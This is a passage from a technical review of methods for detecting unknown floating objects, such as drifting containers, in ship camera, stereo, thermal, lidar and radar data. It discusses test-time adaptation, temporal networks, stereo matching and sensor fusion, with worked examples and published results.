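Another approach leaves training unchanged and adjusts the network to each image as it arrives. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) first estimates whether the whole scene looks different from the training images, then corrects for the difference, and then decides which pixels are unknown.

It uses batch normalisation, a standard part of many networks. After each layer, this step subtracts a mean from the responses and divides by a standard deviation, to keep the next layer's inputs in the range it was trained on. Both values come from the training images, so they no longer fit when fog shifts the responses.

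ATTA calculates the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, of the responses in the new image and compares them with the stored values, μₜ and σₜ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two normal distributions is:

ln(σₜ/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μₜ)²] / (2σₜ²) − ½

Suppose the stored mean is 4 and the stored standard deviation 2. A clear frame with a mean of 4.1 and the same spread has a divergence of about 0.001. If fog halves every response, the mean falls to 2 and the standard deviation to 1, and the divergence is 0.82. ATTA adds up these values over the layers and converts the total into a probability, P, that the scene has shifted. It then mixes the two sets of values:

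new mean = P × μ + (1 − P) × μₜ

new variance = P × σ² + (1 − P) × σₜ²

If P is 0.9, the mixed mean for the foggy frame is 2.2 and the mixed standard deviation is 1.14. On a clear day, a hull edge gave a response of 8, which was two standard deviations above the mean. In fog its response is 4, which becomes 0 with the stored values and about 1.6 with the mixed values, close to the clear-day value of 2.

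In its second stage, ATTA fits two normal distributions to the novelty scores of all the pixels in the image. It treats the lower-scoring group as known and the higher-scoring group as unknown, ignores pixels in between, and makes one small adjustment to the final part of the network so that the network separates the groups more confidently. It starts again from the original network for each new image.

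ATTA greatly reduced false alarms under artificial weather. On Fishyscapes Static, PEBAL's false-alarm rate was 1.5%. It rose to 97% when fog, colour changes and blur were added, and fell to 2.9% with ATTA. Fog alone reduced PEBAL's AUROC to 0.48, which is no better than guessing, and ATTA restored it to 0.99. The energy score's false-alarm rate rose from 18% to 90% under the combined changes and fell to 19% with ATTA.

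Gao, Yan and He chose ATTA's settings on that same artificial test, so its results on real road images are better evidence. ATTA cut PEBAL's false-alarm rate from 45% to 34% on RoadAnomaly and from 12.7% to 2.8% on RoadObstacle21, where it also raised average precision from 5 to 76.5.

Estimating the shift also helped. An older technique always uses the new image's own mean and spread, as if P were 1. On Lost & Found, whose images closely resemble the training set, this raised PEBAL's false-alarm rate from 5% to 29%, while ATTA left the rate almost unchanged.

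However, the estimate of P can be wrong because the mean and spread cover everything in the frame, including any unknown object. On a clear day, a small unmanned boat might drift so close to a floating container that its plain steel side fills most of the view and produces few strong responses. If the mean is again 2 and the standard deviation 1, P is again 0.9, and ATTA corrects for fog even though there is none. The correction moves the average response from one standard deviation below normal to about 0.2 below, so the container may look more familiar to the later layers.

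The second stage could also go wrong in this case. If sea and sky still cover part of the frame, ATTA may find two groups of scores. If the container covers the whole frame, the method would split the container's pixels into two groups and label the less strange group as known. ATTA also fits two groups to a frame of open sea with no unknown object, and the higher-scoring group may consist of sun glitter.

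These failures follow from the formulas. The published road results average over objects of all sizes, so they do not show how often the failures would happen. The extreme case should be rare for a large ship, because anything that fills the frame is already alongside. Large known objects could cause trouble more often, because the scene also changes for reasons unrelated to weather when a ferry passes close to a tanker or enters a lock.

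A ship's video might also allow a steadier estimate of P, since fog lasts for many more frames than a passing object. On RoadAnomaly, carrying the adjustments over from image to image raised the false-alarm rate from 34% to between 51% and 68%, but those images came from unrelated places, and frames from one ship are much more alike. However, a container in view for several minutes could gradually become part of what the network treats as normal.

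ATTA increased the processing time per image from 1.2 to 2.7 seconds on an older graphics card. Its first stage needs batch normalisation, so networks that normalise each image by itself can use only the second stage. In one test, that stage alone raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.954 to 0.965.

### Naming the type of change

The methods above still reduce each image to one novelty score. Jaziri and colleagues object that such a score does not show the kind of change, and they prove a version of the following argument. In the earlier invented example, the foggy ferry and the container both had an energy score of −3.5. Among images that all receive this score, one voyage could have mostly ferries and another mostly containers. Their scores would be identical, so nobody could tell the voyages apart by their scores.

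Their remedy, called DISC, calculates many numbers per image. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove artificial noise from images like those in the training set. DISC adds noise to a new image at several strengths and has the model clean up each copy. Light noise hides only fine detail, while heavy noise leaves little but broad shapes. At each strength, DISC compares the noisy and cleaned copies in several ways, including differences in pixels, local contrast and structure, texture, and the features that a second network extracts. A small classifier then learns which pattern of results belongs to which kind of change.

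The tests used five kinds of change for each of two image collections. For small photographs of ten kinds of object, the changes were subtle adversarial alterations, mirror images, black pixels over a fifth of the picture, photographs of butterflies, and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, the changes were three variants of it, small photographs, and digits. The table shows how often a trained classifier named the correct kind.

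| Information given to the classifier | Small photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 43% | 23% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 50% | 19% |
| All the ordinary scores together | 71% | 34% |
| DISC | 71% | 62% |

On ImageNet, single scores did little better than guessing among five kinds, while DISC did far better. On the small photographs, combining the ordinary scores worked as well as DISC, so the benefit there came from using several scores, and the diffusion model added nothing measurable. For the simpler task of telling familiar from unfamiliar images, DISC had an AUROC of 0.83 on the small photographs, compared with 0.84 for the Mahalanobis distance.

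The proof supports DISC less strongly than it may seem to, because the same construction works for any fixed list of numbers that several different images can share. A longer list makes such sharing less likely in practice but cannot rule it out.

A more practical limit is that Jaziri and colleagues treat each collection or alteration as a separate kind. Their classifier learns to tell butterflies from black pixels, but they did not test whether it would recognize a new kind of object as an object and a new kind of weather as weather. The classifier also needs examples of every kind it should name. If its list contained only fog, glare and containers, it would have to call a drifting fish cage one of the three. This repeats the original problem of the fixed class list at a higher level. Grouping the images without labels avoids this problem, but got only 51% right on the small photographs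 and 48% on ImageNet.

The simplest use of DISC on a ship might be to recognise common conditions such as fog and darkness, for which engineers can collect many examples, and to treat anything else unfamiliar as a possible object. This takes considerable computation, because each image must pass through the diffusion model at every noise strength. DISC also describes the whole image, so a container of 20 pixels would hardly affect its numbers.

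### Looking for gaps in the road

The method in Yan and Elger (2026), *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, starts from the road, a surface the network knows well, and needs no further training. The segmentation network proposes 100 regions for each image, and the region in one particular position nearly always covers the road. The method traces the outer edge of this region and fills in the shape. Any part of the filled shape that the network did not mark as road is a gap where something may be standing.

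Cars and pedestrians also leave gaps, so the method cuts out each gap as a small picture and gives it to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs that can measure how well a picture fits a phrase. The phrases describe the 19 known classes, for example a normal car on the road. Optional phrases are deliberately vague, such as "an unexpected object on the road". If CLIP gives one of the known classes a probability above 0.8, the gap receives a novelty score of 0.05. Otherwise it receives 0.99. The rest of the image keeps a score based on how confidently the network recognised each pixel.

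This separates the two changes differently from SEM. A car with a strange appearance may leave a gap, but CLIP was trained on far more varied pictures than the segmentation network, so it may still recognise the car. Yan and Elger report the best average precision on Lost & Found, and better results on most measures than Maskomaly, the earlier method they built on.

The CLIP check has the same problem as softmax, because its probabilities compare only the phrases it is given. If all of them describe known classes, an unknown object that is slightly more like a car than any of the other classes can still get a high probability for "car". The vague phrases can lower that probability, but only if CLIP matches the object to them.

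Some programs used at sea already do something like the first half of the method, finding the largest patch of water and reporting whatever interrupts it. The second half might also be useful there, since engineers could add phrases for foam, sun glitter and wakes to discard many gaps that are only water. I am less hopeful about reflections, because a good reflection of a boat looks like a boat to a person, and CLIP would probably classify it as one too.

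The filled shape covers only gaps with water on all sides. A distant container often touches the line between sea and sky, so the method would treat it as part of the background. Nearer objects are more likely to be surrounded by water, but a ship needs to detect them before they are that close.

### Assumptions that a ship may break

Road methods benefit from a surface that stays still and looks much the same from one frame to the next, although this is only partly true even on land. Gao, Yan and He observed that earlier monitors mistook the colours and textures of village and mountain roads for unknown objects, and that photographs taken from beside the road also caused errors. Water changes colour and texture within a single voyage, and swell constantly moves the camera. A monitor that makes errors on a gravel road would probably make more on a rough sea, though we can't tell from the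 road results how many more.

Size is probably the larger obstacle. In a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, one metre covers about 33 pixels at a distance of 50 metres, where a driver in town might need to notice a fallen box. A box half a metre wide and 40 centimetres high would cover about 220 pixels. At 1 km, one metre covers fewer than two pixels, so a 12-metre container lying sideways to the ship and rising half a metre above the water would be about 20 pixels long and one pixel high.

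A longer lens would enlarge the container but narrow the view, so it would have to be aimed at the right spot. Cutting the frame into overlapping tiles and enlarging each one would make the container larger in the network's input without adding any detail. Either change would also alter the statistics that SEM and ATTA depend on, so engineers would have to recalculate those statistics for the new images.

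## Using motion, geometry and other sensors to confirm an object

Most of the road methods work on one image at a time, but a ship records video and may also carry a second camera, a motion sensor and a radar. Its software can use these to check whether a shape on the water behaves like a solid object. A hull keeps its form over time, looks the same from two nearby positions and returns a radar echo, while a flash of sunlight usually does none of these. The checks don't depend on a list of object classes, so in principle they can confirm a container as easily as a ferry.

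These checks can also reject real objects. A drifting net bends with the waves, a distant buoy may be too small to match between two cameras, and a waterlogged tree trunk returns hardly any radar echo. Training images are likely to lack such objects too, so a check that removes many false alarms could still make a ship less safe.

### Change from one frame to the next

When water moves, a boat's reflection stretches and breaks up while the boat keeps its shape. Žust and Kristan (2022), in *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, used this difference to extend WaSR, a segmentation network that labels each frame on its own. Their version, WaSR-T, uses the five preceding frames to help label the current one.

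WaSR-T passes each of six frames through the same encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a grid of features. A small layer then halves the number of features in each grid cell to make room for information about change. The network stacks the six grids in time order and runs a learnt filter over them. At each position, the filter covers three by three cells in all six grids, so it can capture how a patch has changed even if the patch has moved slightly. The network joins the result to the features of the current frame before its last stage labels the pixels.

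On a boat, the network keeps features from earlier frames in memory and processes only the new frame. It runs at about 10 frames a second, compared with 15 for WaSR.

Žust and Kristan tested both networks on MODS, a set of about 100 annotated video sequences filmed from a small boat. They counted false detections over all the visible water and separately within 15 metres of the boat, an area they call the danger zone. They also compared two sets of training images, one with 1,325 images and one with the same images plus 153 that show reflections, glitter or low light.

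| Network | Training images | False detections, all water | False detections, danger zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaSR | 1,325 | 2,625 | 561 |
| WaSR | 1,478 | 2,492 | 629 |
| WaSR-T | 1,325 | 2,273 | 655 |
| WaSR-T | 1,478 | 1,540 | 261 |

The paper's main result is that WaSR-T makes 41% fewer false detections overall and over 53% fewer in the danger zone. This compares the first row with the last, so both the network and the training images changed. When both networks train on the larger set, the reductions are 38% and 59%. Each change alone achieved little and slightly increased false detections in the danger zone. The network apparently needs both the earlier frames and enough training examples of moving reflections.

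Using a single earlier frame gave much of the benefit, cutting false detections by 30% overall and 39% in the danger zone. Averaging the features over six frames, with no learnt filter, also reduced the overall count, to 1,771. But it left 474 false detections in the danger zone, compared with 261 for the filter. Averaging can smooth out a brief flash, but a large reflection close to the boat remains, and the filter can use the way it moves.

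WaSR-T found 92% of the marked obstacles on MODS, the same share as WaSR, so it raised fewer false alarms without losing detections. This is more reassuring for boats than for objects that move like water. Six frames at 10 frames a second cover only half a second. In that time, a plastic sheet or a mat of weed bends with the surface, and a wave may wash over the visible corner of a container. A network trained to treat local changes of shape as a sign of water could label any of these objects as water.

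Reflections on completely still water do not change, and Žust and Kristan found that WaSR-T mistook some of them for obstacles. Both networks also missed small objects hidden among reflections.

Camera motion could add to the difficulty. If a ship's bow pitches at 5 degrees a second, the image from a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view shifts up or down by about 70 pixels in half a second. The three-by-three block of cells allows for small movements, but perhaps not for one that large.

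### Why the gain shrank on a more varied collection

On *LaRS*, WaSR-T's advantage over WaSR almost disappeared. Žust and colleagues report an F1 of 62.1% for WaSR-T and 61.6% for WaSR. The small gain came from finding slightly more obstacles (64.7% against 63.4%), not from fewer false alarms, as a slightly smaller share of WaSR-T's reports were real (59.7% against 59.9%).

They suspect that *LaRS* contains enough varied training images for a single-frame network to learn what reflections look like. Their experiments with the network K-Net fit this explanation, because adding the same 153 images to its training greatly reduced its false reports on *LaRS*. Those images hardly helped WaSR on MODS, however, so the benefit of more examples depends on the network and the test as well as the images.

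Part of the result may also be due to WaSR making different kinds of error on the two datasets. On MODS, 95% of its reports were already correct, and many of the rest came from reflections and glitter. On LaRS, about 40% of its reports were false, and it missed more than a third of the obstacles. If many of those errors came from unfamiliar shores or tiny objects, better recognition of moving reflections could not remove them.

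The videos differ as well. MODS comes from one type of small boat, while LaRS combines web videos, new recordings and older collections. The frame rate, the boat's speed and the camera's height all affect how much a reflection changes between frames, so a pattern learnt from one source may not fit another. Nobody has tested this explanation separately.

WaSR's failures guided the choice of test images, so the choice should, if anything, have favoured WaSR-T. But the two networks are so similar that WaSR-T may have failed on many of the same frames.

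Earlier frames helped at night, probably because random sensor noise changes between frames while a dim hull does not. But K-Net, which uses one frame, reached 73.4% over all conditions. Using a better single-frame network improved results on *LaRS* far more than adding frames did.

### Two cameras

Glitter depends on the angle of view, so two cameras side by side record flashes from different patches of water, but both record the same buoy. In *Stereo obstacle detection for unmanned surface vehicles by IMU-assisted semantic segmentation*, Bovcon, Mandeljc and colleagues (2018) used this difference to check detections on a small unmanned boat.

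One stereo-camera system finds possible obstacles in the left and right images separately. For each detection in the left image, the positions of the two cameras determine a line in the right image on which the same object must lie. The software looks for a matching detection near that line, compares the two patches pixel by pixel, and accepts the match only if their similarity exceeds 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. If only one camera produced a detection, the software searches a larger area of the other image for a similar patch. It discards any detection that fails both searches.

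They recorded 28 sequences off the coast of Slovenia, of which 12 contained sun glitter and 16 contained strong reflections. Some sequences contained both.

| Sequences | False detections, one camera | False detections, two cameras | Obstacles found, one camera | Obstacles found, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glitter | 975 | 14 | 137 | 136 |
| Reflections | 1,027 | 74 | 592 | 527 |
| All 28 | 1,708 | 82 | 682 | 617 |

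In glitter, the check removed nearly all the false detections and one real one. The glitter sequences last only about six and a half minutes, so the 14 false detections that remained still amount to about one every half minute. The check tests only separate detections on the water, so it does not correct a broad patch of glare that the network has labelled as part of the shore.

The whole net loss of 65 real detections came from the reflection sequences. In one example from Bovcon and colleagues, the check removed a real buoy because it looked so small at that distance. A distant container would be at similar risk, since a few pixels of noise or spray can make two small patches look different. The check also accepted some foam, which keeps its shape long enough for both cameras to record the same patch.

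Reflections in calm water are harder to rule out than glitter. The mirror image of a boat looks the same to both cameras, as if a second boat hung upside down beneath the surface, so it would pass a test based on appearance. Measuring distance could expose it, because the matched points would lie below the water.

That measurement requires the cameras to be far apart or the object to be close. If two cameras are one metre apart, an object's position differs between their images by the number of pixels that one metre covers at the object's distance. With the 60-degree camera above, this is fewer than two pixels at 1 km, so an error of up to half a pixel either way would place the object anywhere between about 770 metres and 1.4 km away.

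Older stereo systems looked for objects that rise above the plane of the water. Bovcon and colleagues point out that this misses small buoys and floating debris, and that calm water may have too little texture for the system to locate the plane. Matching by appearance works better for a container that floats level with the surface, but it also picks up foam.

### The horizon and the chart

Open water cannot appear above the horizon, or sky below it. Bovcon and colleagues calculated the horizon's position from an inertial sensor, which measures the boat's pitch and roll, and used it to rule out impossible labels. Even with one camera, this raised the number of obstacles found from 264 to 682 out of 888 and cut the average error in the position of the water's edge from 8.4% of the image height to 5.9%. False detections also rose from 1,156 to 1,708, so the horizon alone could not replace the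 stereo check. When the boat moved abruptly, the sensor's estimate lagged behind the real horizon.

A filter can also use the skyline to delete detections. In the 2026 thermal contest that Kiefer and colleagues describe, the third-placed team discarded any buoy or similar marker that its detector placed above the skyline. This raised the team's average precision by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale.

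On a ship, a small error in the estimated horizon could cause the filter to remove a real hazard. From a camera 20 metres above the sea, a container 1.2 km away appears only about 0.8 degrees below the horizon. If the estimate were one degree too low, the filter would place the container in the sky and remove it. Leaving a margin around the line would be safer, but distant objects cluster there, so the margin would also keep many of the false detections.

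Detections can also be checked against nautical charts, which show where buoys should be. In the 2026 contest on matching buoys to a chart, the winner found 69% of the buoys, and 92% of its reports were correct. A charted buoy can explain a detection, but a missing match is no reason to discard one, because charts don't show where drifting containers or loose buoys are.

### Looking above a suspected reflection

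Yalcin and Ekenel built a filter that removes reflections, using the fact that a reflection appears directly below its boat. Detectors usually draw many overlapping boxes, and the real boat gets more boxes, with higher confidence scores, than its reflection. The filter adds up the confidence scores of all the boxes covering each pixel, separately for each class. It then moves each box up slightly. If this raises the average total inside the box, and the box's own confidence is below 0.3, the filter deletes the box as a probable reflection.

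When applied to Co-DETR, the study's best detector, on the same 152 photographs, the filter cut false boxes by 34.64%, from 14,120 to 9,228, and true boxes by 1.65%, from 483 to 475. The boats it wrongly removed were mostly in crowded marinas, where one boat appears directly above another in the image.

The reduction is of limited use because it still leaves 9,228 false boxes, about 60 per photograph. Most detectors discard weak boxes anyway. A simple confidence threshold of 0.3 left only 344 false boxes, though it also reduced the number of boats found to 428. The filter deletes only boxes below 0.3, so it could not have removed any of those 344 and would not help a ship that already uses that threshold. It is useful for systems that keep weak boxes to avoid missing obstacles.

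Suppose a detector labels a container as a boat with a confidence of 0.2, and a ferry with a total confidence of 0.9 lies just above it in the image. If moving the container's box up makes it overlap the ferry's box by 1%, the average confidence inside it rises from 0.20 to about 0.207. Because of that rise, the filter would delete the container, even though it lies between the ship and the ferry. The photographs contained only marked boats, so the published loss of 1.65% does not show how often this would happen.

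### Teaching the network about water

A different approach is to improve the training labels so that the network makes fewer mistakes on water. Labelling every pixel of a sea image takes about 20 minutes. In *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*, Žust and Kristan (2022) instead used labels that take about one minute. An annotator draws a line along the water's edge and a box around each floating obstacle, and the boat's inertial sensor provides the horizon.

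These marks are enough to label many pixels. Everything below the water's edge and outside the boxes must be water. Pixels just above the edge must be shore or pier, though the method gives them less weight the further they are from it. A box contains both obstacle and water pixels, so the network has to infer the obstacle's shape. In the first phase of training, each box adds a penalty if the predicted obstacle does not span its width and height.

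The method then estimates a label for each remaining pixel by comparing it with the average features of the water, the sky, the shore and each individual obstacle in the image. Finally, it retrains the network on the completed labels.

On MODS, WaSR's F1 rose from 93.5% with full labels to 94.9% with quick labels. In the danger zone, it rose from 88.6% to 93.7%. WaSR-T reached almost the same danger-zone score, 93.6%, by using earlier frames and extra images. A single-frame network with better training can therefore match the gain from motion, at least on this test. DeepLabV3, an older general-purpose network, improved far more with quick labels, from 31.3% to 90.3% in the danger zone.

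Žust and Kristan suggest that the quick labels work better because they train the network to find whole obstacles, whereas full labels train it to get as many pixels right as possible. This could matter for small objects such as a distant container, which adds almost nothing to a total over all pixels but would still have its own penalty if an annotator had drawn a box around it.

The network must also work on unfamiliar water. One test trained it only on images from the small boat, then ran it on videos from Singapore, mostly from cameras on shore. F1 was 75.8% after training with full labels and 80.9% with quick ones. With quick labels, the network found 71.7% of the obstacles, compared with 67.0% with full labels, and a larger share of its detections were real. Adding quickly labelled Singapore images to the training raised the share of obstacles found to 90.2%, but lowered the share of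 detections that were real to 85.6%. An existing method for adapting networks to new surroundings reduced F1 to 56.2%.

With the quick labels, anything on the water without a box becomes an example of water. If an annotator overlooks a half-sunk log, the network learns to ignore logs like it. Full labels can contain the same mistake, but an annotator who spends 20 minutes on an image is probably less likely to miss the log.

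### Heat, laser pulses and radar echoes

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off, so it works without daylight. The 2026 thermal contest used images from German, British and Dutch waters, with objects labelled as either vessels or navigational objects such as buoys. The winner's average precision was 48.7, against 31.4 for the organisers' plain detector. The main difficulty was the objects' small size, since half of the navigational objects were smaller than about 8 by 19 pixels. The winning program combined six networks and took two to three minutes per image on a powerful graphics card, which is too slow for a ship's look-out.

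The contest did not include a class of unknown objects, but it did show how much the labels matter. Correcting inconsistent annotations of wind turbines raised the third-placed team's score by 2.7 points, the largest gain from any single technique in the contest.

A thermal camera can miss an object that is about the same temperature as the sea around it. An engine or a person is usually warmer than the sea, but a container that has floated for weeks, with water washing over it, may be almost the same temperature. Thin haze affects thermal cameras less than ordinary ones, but thick fog with large droplets can block both.

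Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Calm water reflects most of each pulse away from the ship, so a hull stands out as a group of returns surrounded by empty space. Lidar can confirm a boat at night, and it normally detects no solid surface where the camera shows the boat's reflection. But Kristan and colleagues note that range scanners have limited resolution and separate water from land poorly at a distance. A container with half a metre above the water may return only a few pulses. Fog droplets scatter the light and can also produce returns.

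Marine radar works in fog and darkness. Its main source of confusion is sea clutter, the echoes from waves, which are strongest near the ship and increase in rough weather. Operators can reduce the radar's sensitivity at short range to hide the clutter, but this may also hide a small boat or a container. Radars also compare successive sweeps, because echoes from waves change faster than echoes from ships, but an object that disappears behind every second wave will look more like clutter. Bovcon and colleagues cite a project in which an unmanned boat's radar had trouble detecting small obstacles closer than 200 metres.

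Software that combines several sensors may still use them poorly. In the 2026 contest that combined an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and lidar, the drop at night extended beyond movable obstacles. Averaged over all four classes, the winner's intersection over union fell from 93% to 71%, while the next two teams fell from about 90% to 38%. One likely reason is that the colour image is enough for most daytime scenes, so a network can learn to depend on it and neglect the other two inputs. The winner had explicitly trained for poor visibility. The organisers' reference network did better at night, scoring 76% overall but only 37% for movable obstacles. These figures do not show how much each sensor contributed.

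### What a missing echo means

The simplest way to combine sensors is to require two of them to agree. In a hypothetical example, a camera system detects 80% of floating containers and a radar detects 50%. Each raises a false alarm on 5% of the 360 checks it makes in an hour, and their errors are independent.

| The ship responds to | False alarms an hour | Containers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 18 | 80% |
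| Radar alone | 18 | 50% |
| Both together | 0.9 | 40% |
| Either one | 35 | 90% |

Requiring the camera and radar to agree removes 95% of the camera's false alarms, but also half of the containers it found. In practice, the two sensors' errors are not independent. A rough sea produces foam in the camera image and radar clutter at the same time, and a container low in the water is hard for both sensors to detect. In thick fog the camera may detect nothing, and a rule that required agreement would discard the radar's detections too.

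A better rule would take account of how likely the second sensor was to detect the object at all. The calculation uses odds, the probability that the object is real divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this radar result if the object is real) / (chance of this result if it is not)

If the camera evidence gives a 50% chance of a real container, the odds are 1. An echo multiplies them by 0.5/0.05, or 10, which raises the probability to about 91%. No echo multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, which lowers it only to about 34%.

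Radar might detect a ferry 99% of the time, so the lack of an echo multiplies the odds that an apparent ferry is real by 0.01/0.95, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 1%. A ship could therefore safely discard an apparent ferry that returns no echo, since it is probably a reflection, but it should keep watching an apparent container.

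## Finding unknown objects in ship images: methods and tests

Weighing radar evidence against camera evidence only helps if the camera software reports the container. A few researchers have tested ways of finding unknown objects in images of the sea, but they used different images and defined "unknown" differently, so nobody can rank the methods by their published figures.

### Searching for what does not repeat

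Most small patches of open water look much like other patches in the same frame, while a patch showing part of a floating container usually doesn't. *Unidentified Floating Object Detection in Maritime Environment*, by Venkatrayappa, Desolneux and colleagues, presents a detector built on this difference. It needs no training images or list of classes, because it learns what the water looks like from the frame being processed.

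The program cuts the frame into overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels and learns 128 small patterns that, combined a few at a time, reproduce most patches closely. It rebuilds the frame from these patterns and subtracts the result from the original. Waves and sky mostly cancel out, leaving noise plus anything the patterns reproduced badly. The program does this with the frame at four sizes to find both large and small objects.

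A statistical test then separates objects from noise. The program rescales the remainder so that its values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it smooths them over small discs to bring out compact shapes. For each smoothed value u it calculates a number of false alarms (NFA):

NFA = N × P(U ≥ u)

N is the number of values the program tests in the frame, and P(U ≥ u) is the chance that pure noise produces a value of at least u. The NFA is therefore the average number of values this high in a frame of pure noise. The program keeps the value if its NFA is below a limit, ε, and it tests unusually low values in the same way.

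One of the test videos has frames of 640 by 352 pixels. If each smaller copy has half the width and height of the one before, the four copies contain about 299,000 pixels in total. With three colours and three disc sizes, that makes about 2.7 million tests. At ε = 0.01, the detection threshold is about 5.8 standard deviations above the mean, a value that noise would reach only once in 270 million tests. At ε = 100, the threshold is about 4 standard deviations.

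The designer can thus directly set the number of false alarms caused by noise, but not by foam. Venkatrayappa and colleagues therefore discard any detection that contains none of the 400 or so most prominent corners and textured points in the frame. On a rough sea, wave crests could account for most of those points, and this step might then remove a small container along with the foam.

The program was tested on seven short videos, some of them clips from YouTube, with 1,996 frames in total. An object counted as found if the program's boxes covered more than 30% of it. The "false" columns give the share of reported boxes that contained no object.

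| Video | Camera | Found, ε = 0.01 | False, ε = 0.01 | Found, ε = 100 | False, ε = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating containers | on board | 81% | 3% | 93% | 1% |
| Wreckage of a ship | on board | 70% | 8% | 85% | 12% |
| Debris of varying size | on board | 55% | 14% | 69% | 37% |
| Space capsule | on board | 89% | 17% | 92% | 20% |
| Large ships | on shore | 53% | 7% | 51% | 19% |
| Rain and wind | moving | 79% | 31% | 99% | 51% |
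| Small, distant objects | moving | 65% | 46% | 87% | 54% |

The container result is the most direct evidence so far that software can find a floating container in images from a ship. But it comes from one clip of 300 frames, which would last 10 seconds at 30 frames a second. All the frames show the same containers on the same sea, so the 93% result is weak evidence of how well the software would work in other conditions.

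The program handles some changes in appearance well because it learns its patterns afresh from each frame. It treats an even layer of fog as part of the repeating pattern and doesn't compare the frame with images from a sunny training day. Changes that affect only one patch of water cause more trouble. In rain and wind, half of the reported boxes were false at the looser setting. A flash of sunlight differs from the surrounding water just as a container does, and Venkatrayappa and colleagues say that the program has limited ability in strong sun glint.

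The result for large ships is probably poor because a big hull contains many similar plates and windows, which the program can learn to reproduce as well as it reproduces waves.

The new program did better than four older programs on most videos but not all. On the containers, a program that learns a fixed background found 84% with 7% of its reports false, close to the new program's result at its stricter setting. In the rain, a general method for finding eye-catching regions found 97% with 40% of its reports false.

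The new program was also slow. On an eight-core laptop, it took about 3 seconds per frame for the container video and 28 seconds per frame for full high-definition video. A ship at 15 knots covers more than 200 metres in 28 seconds. The proposed fix is to reuse the learnt patterns for several frames and update them in the background.

The search does not distinguish known objects from unknown ones, so it reports the ferry as readily as the container. Venkatrayappa and colleagues describe it as an early warning system.

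### Sorting the objects on the water

*MarUCOD* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added the sorting step. The system is meant for coastal defence, where an operator wants alerts about suspicious objects at sea but not about houses and cars on the shore.

The system developed by Yoon and colleagues works in three stages. First, an object detector with a low confidence threshold boxes anything that resembles an object. A segmentation network then finds the land, and the system drops every box there. Finally, a clustering program sorts the remaining boxes into known and unknown objects. Yoon and colleagues report that the system detects unknown objects at a high rate with very few false detections, performs better than the methods they compared it with, and is fast enough for real-time use.

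Montoya and colleagues found that ordinary detectors often draw no box on an unlisted object, and the low threshold addresses this weakness. It also lets through more waves and reflections, so the later stages have more to reject. The land filter depends on a good segmentation. In the foggy *LaRS* scene where several networks labelled a landmass as water, such a filter would keep every box on that land. If a network labelled a container near the beach as part of the shore, the filter would delete the container's box.

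The clustering program uses bisecting K-means. It starts with all the objects in one group, splits the group in two so that each half is as compact as possible, and keeps splitting groups until it has the number it needs. A monitor could form such groups from known objects and measure how far a new object lies from the nearest group.

Several small groups work better than one wide group if the training images include bad weather. In the earlier invented example with two features, clear ferries were at (10, 8), foggy ferries at (4.4, 3.2) and the container at (4, 4). A single group covering all the ferries had its centre at (7, 5.6), so an unknown object at that point would have a distance score of 0. With separate groups for clear and foggy ferries, each with a spread of 1, the same object would score about 12.5. The container would score only 0.8 because it is so close to the foggy ferries.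 Clustering helps detect unknown objects that fall between the groups, but not one that resembles a half-hidden ship.

### Dropout and invented outliers on the SHIPS images

Becktor and colleagues worked only on the sorting step, so their monitor needs another program to find each object first. Their SHIPS collection contains about 14,000 labelled pictures, each showing one object. The pictures come from the team's own recordings, the Singapore videos, online footage of the Danish fjord where the ferry was to run, and general photo collections, so they mix views from ships, shore and elsewhere.

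It combines two techniques. The first creates artificial outliers for the network to learn to reject, because no unknown objects are available during training. For each class, the method fits a normal distribution to the features and samples points from its low-probability edge. The network then learns to give these points a different energy score from real examples.

In the two-feature example, an invented outlier for commercial vessels might lie at (7, 6). The foggy ferry at (4.4, 3.2) lies further out in nearly the same direction, so a network that learnt to reject (7, 6) would probably reject the foggy ferry too. The invented outliers surround each class, including on the side towards which fog moves the features.

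The second technique is Monte Carlo dropout. The network processes the same picture ten times, each time with a random 10% of its internal units switched off, and the monitor compares the ten answers. The amount by which they disagree has a standard formula:

disagreement = H(average of the answers) − average of H(each answer)

Here H(p) = −Σ p log p measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. If two runs each return 50% ferry and 50% leisure craft, both are uncertain, but their probabilities match, so the disagreement is 0. If one run returns 90% ferry and the other 90% leisure craft, the average is still 50–50, but the disagreement is 0.37.

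In theory, this could distinguish a poor view of a known object from an unknown object. Every run should be equally uncertain about the poor view, whereas the runs should disagree about the unknown object because training didn't determine how to classify it. The SHIPS results don't show such a clean split. Disagreement was about 4.5 times as high for unfamiliar images as for known ones, but also about seven times as high for known objects that the network misclassified as for those it classified correctly. Becktor and colleagues also show an unfamiliar image on which the runs largely agreed.

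The table gives the false-alarm rate (FPR95) for SHIPS and for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small everyday photographs.

| Monitor | False alarms, SHIPS | False alarms, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 49% | 31% |
| Invented outliers | 44% | 28% |
| Invented outliers and dropout | 39% | 26% |
| The same, with logit normalisation | 63% | 12% |

Each technique lowered the false alarm rate on SHIPS by four or five percentage points and left the accuracy on known objects almost unchanged. Logit normalisation is a training method that stops the network from reducing its error simply by making its logits larger. It more than halved false alarms on everyday photographs but greatly increased them on ship pictures. Becktor and colleagues suspect this is because the ship collection is small and dominated by certain vessels. It has nearly 4,000 pictures of commercial vessels but only 679 of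 green buoys.

Results for most of the methods in the earlier sections come from everyday photographs and street scenes, and the reversal shows that a method that ranks first on those may rank last on a collection like SHIPS. SHIPS was also an easy test in one respect, because its unfamiliar images showed rooms and textures, which look much less like vessels than a drifting container does.

### Ship types the classifier never learnt

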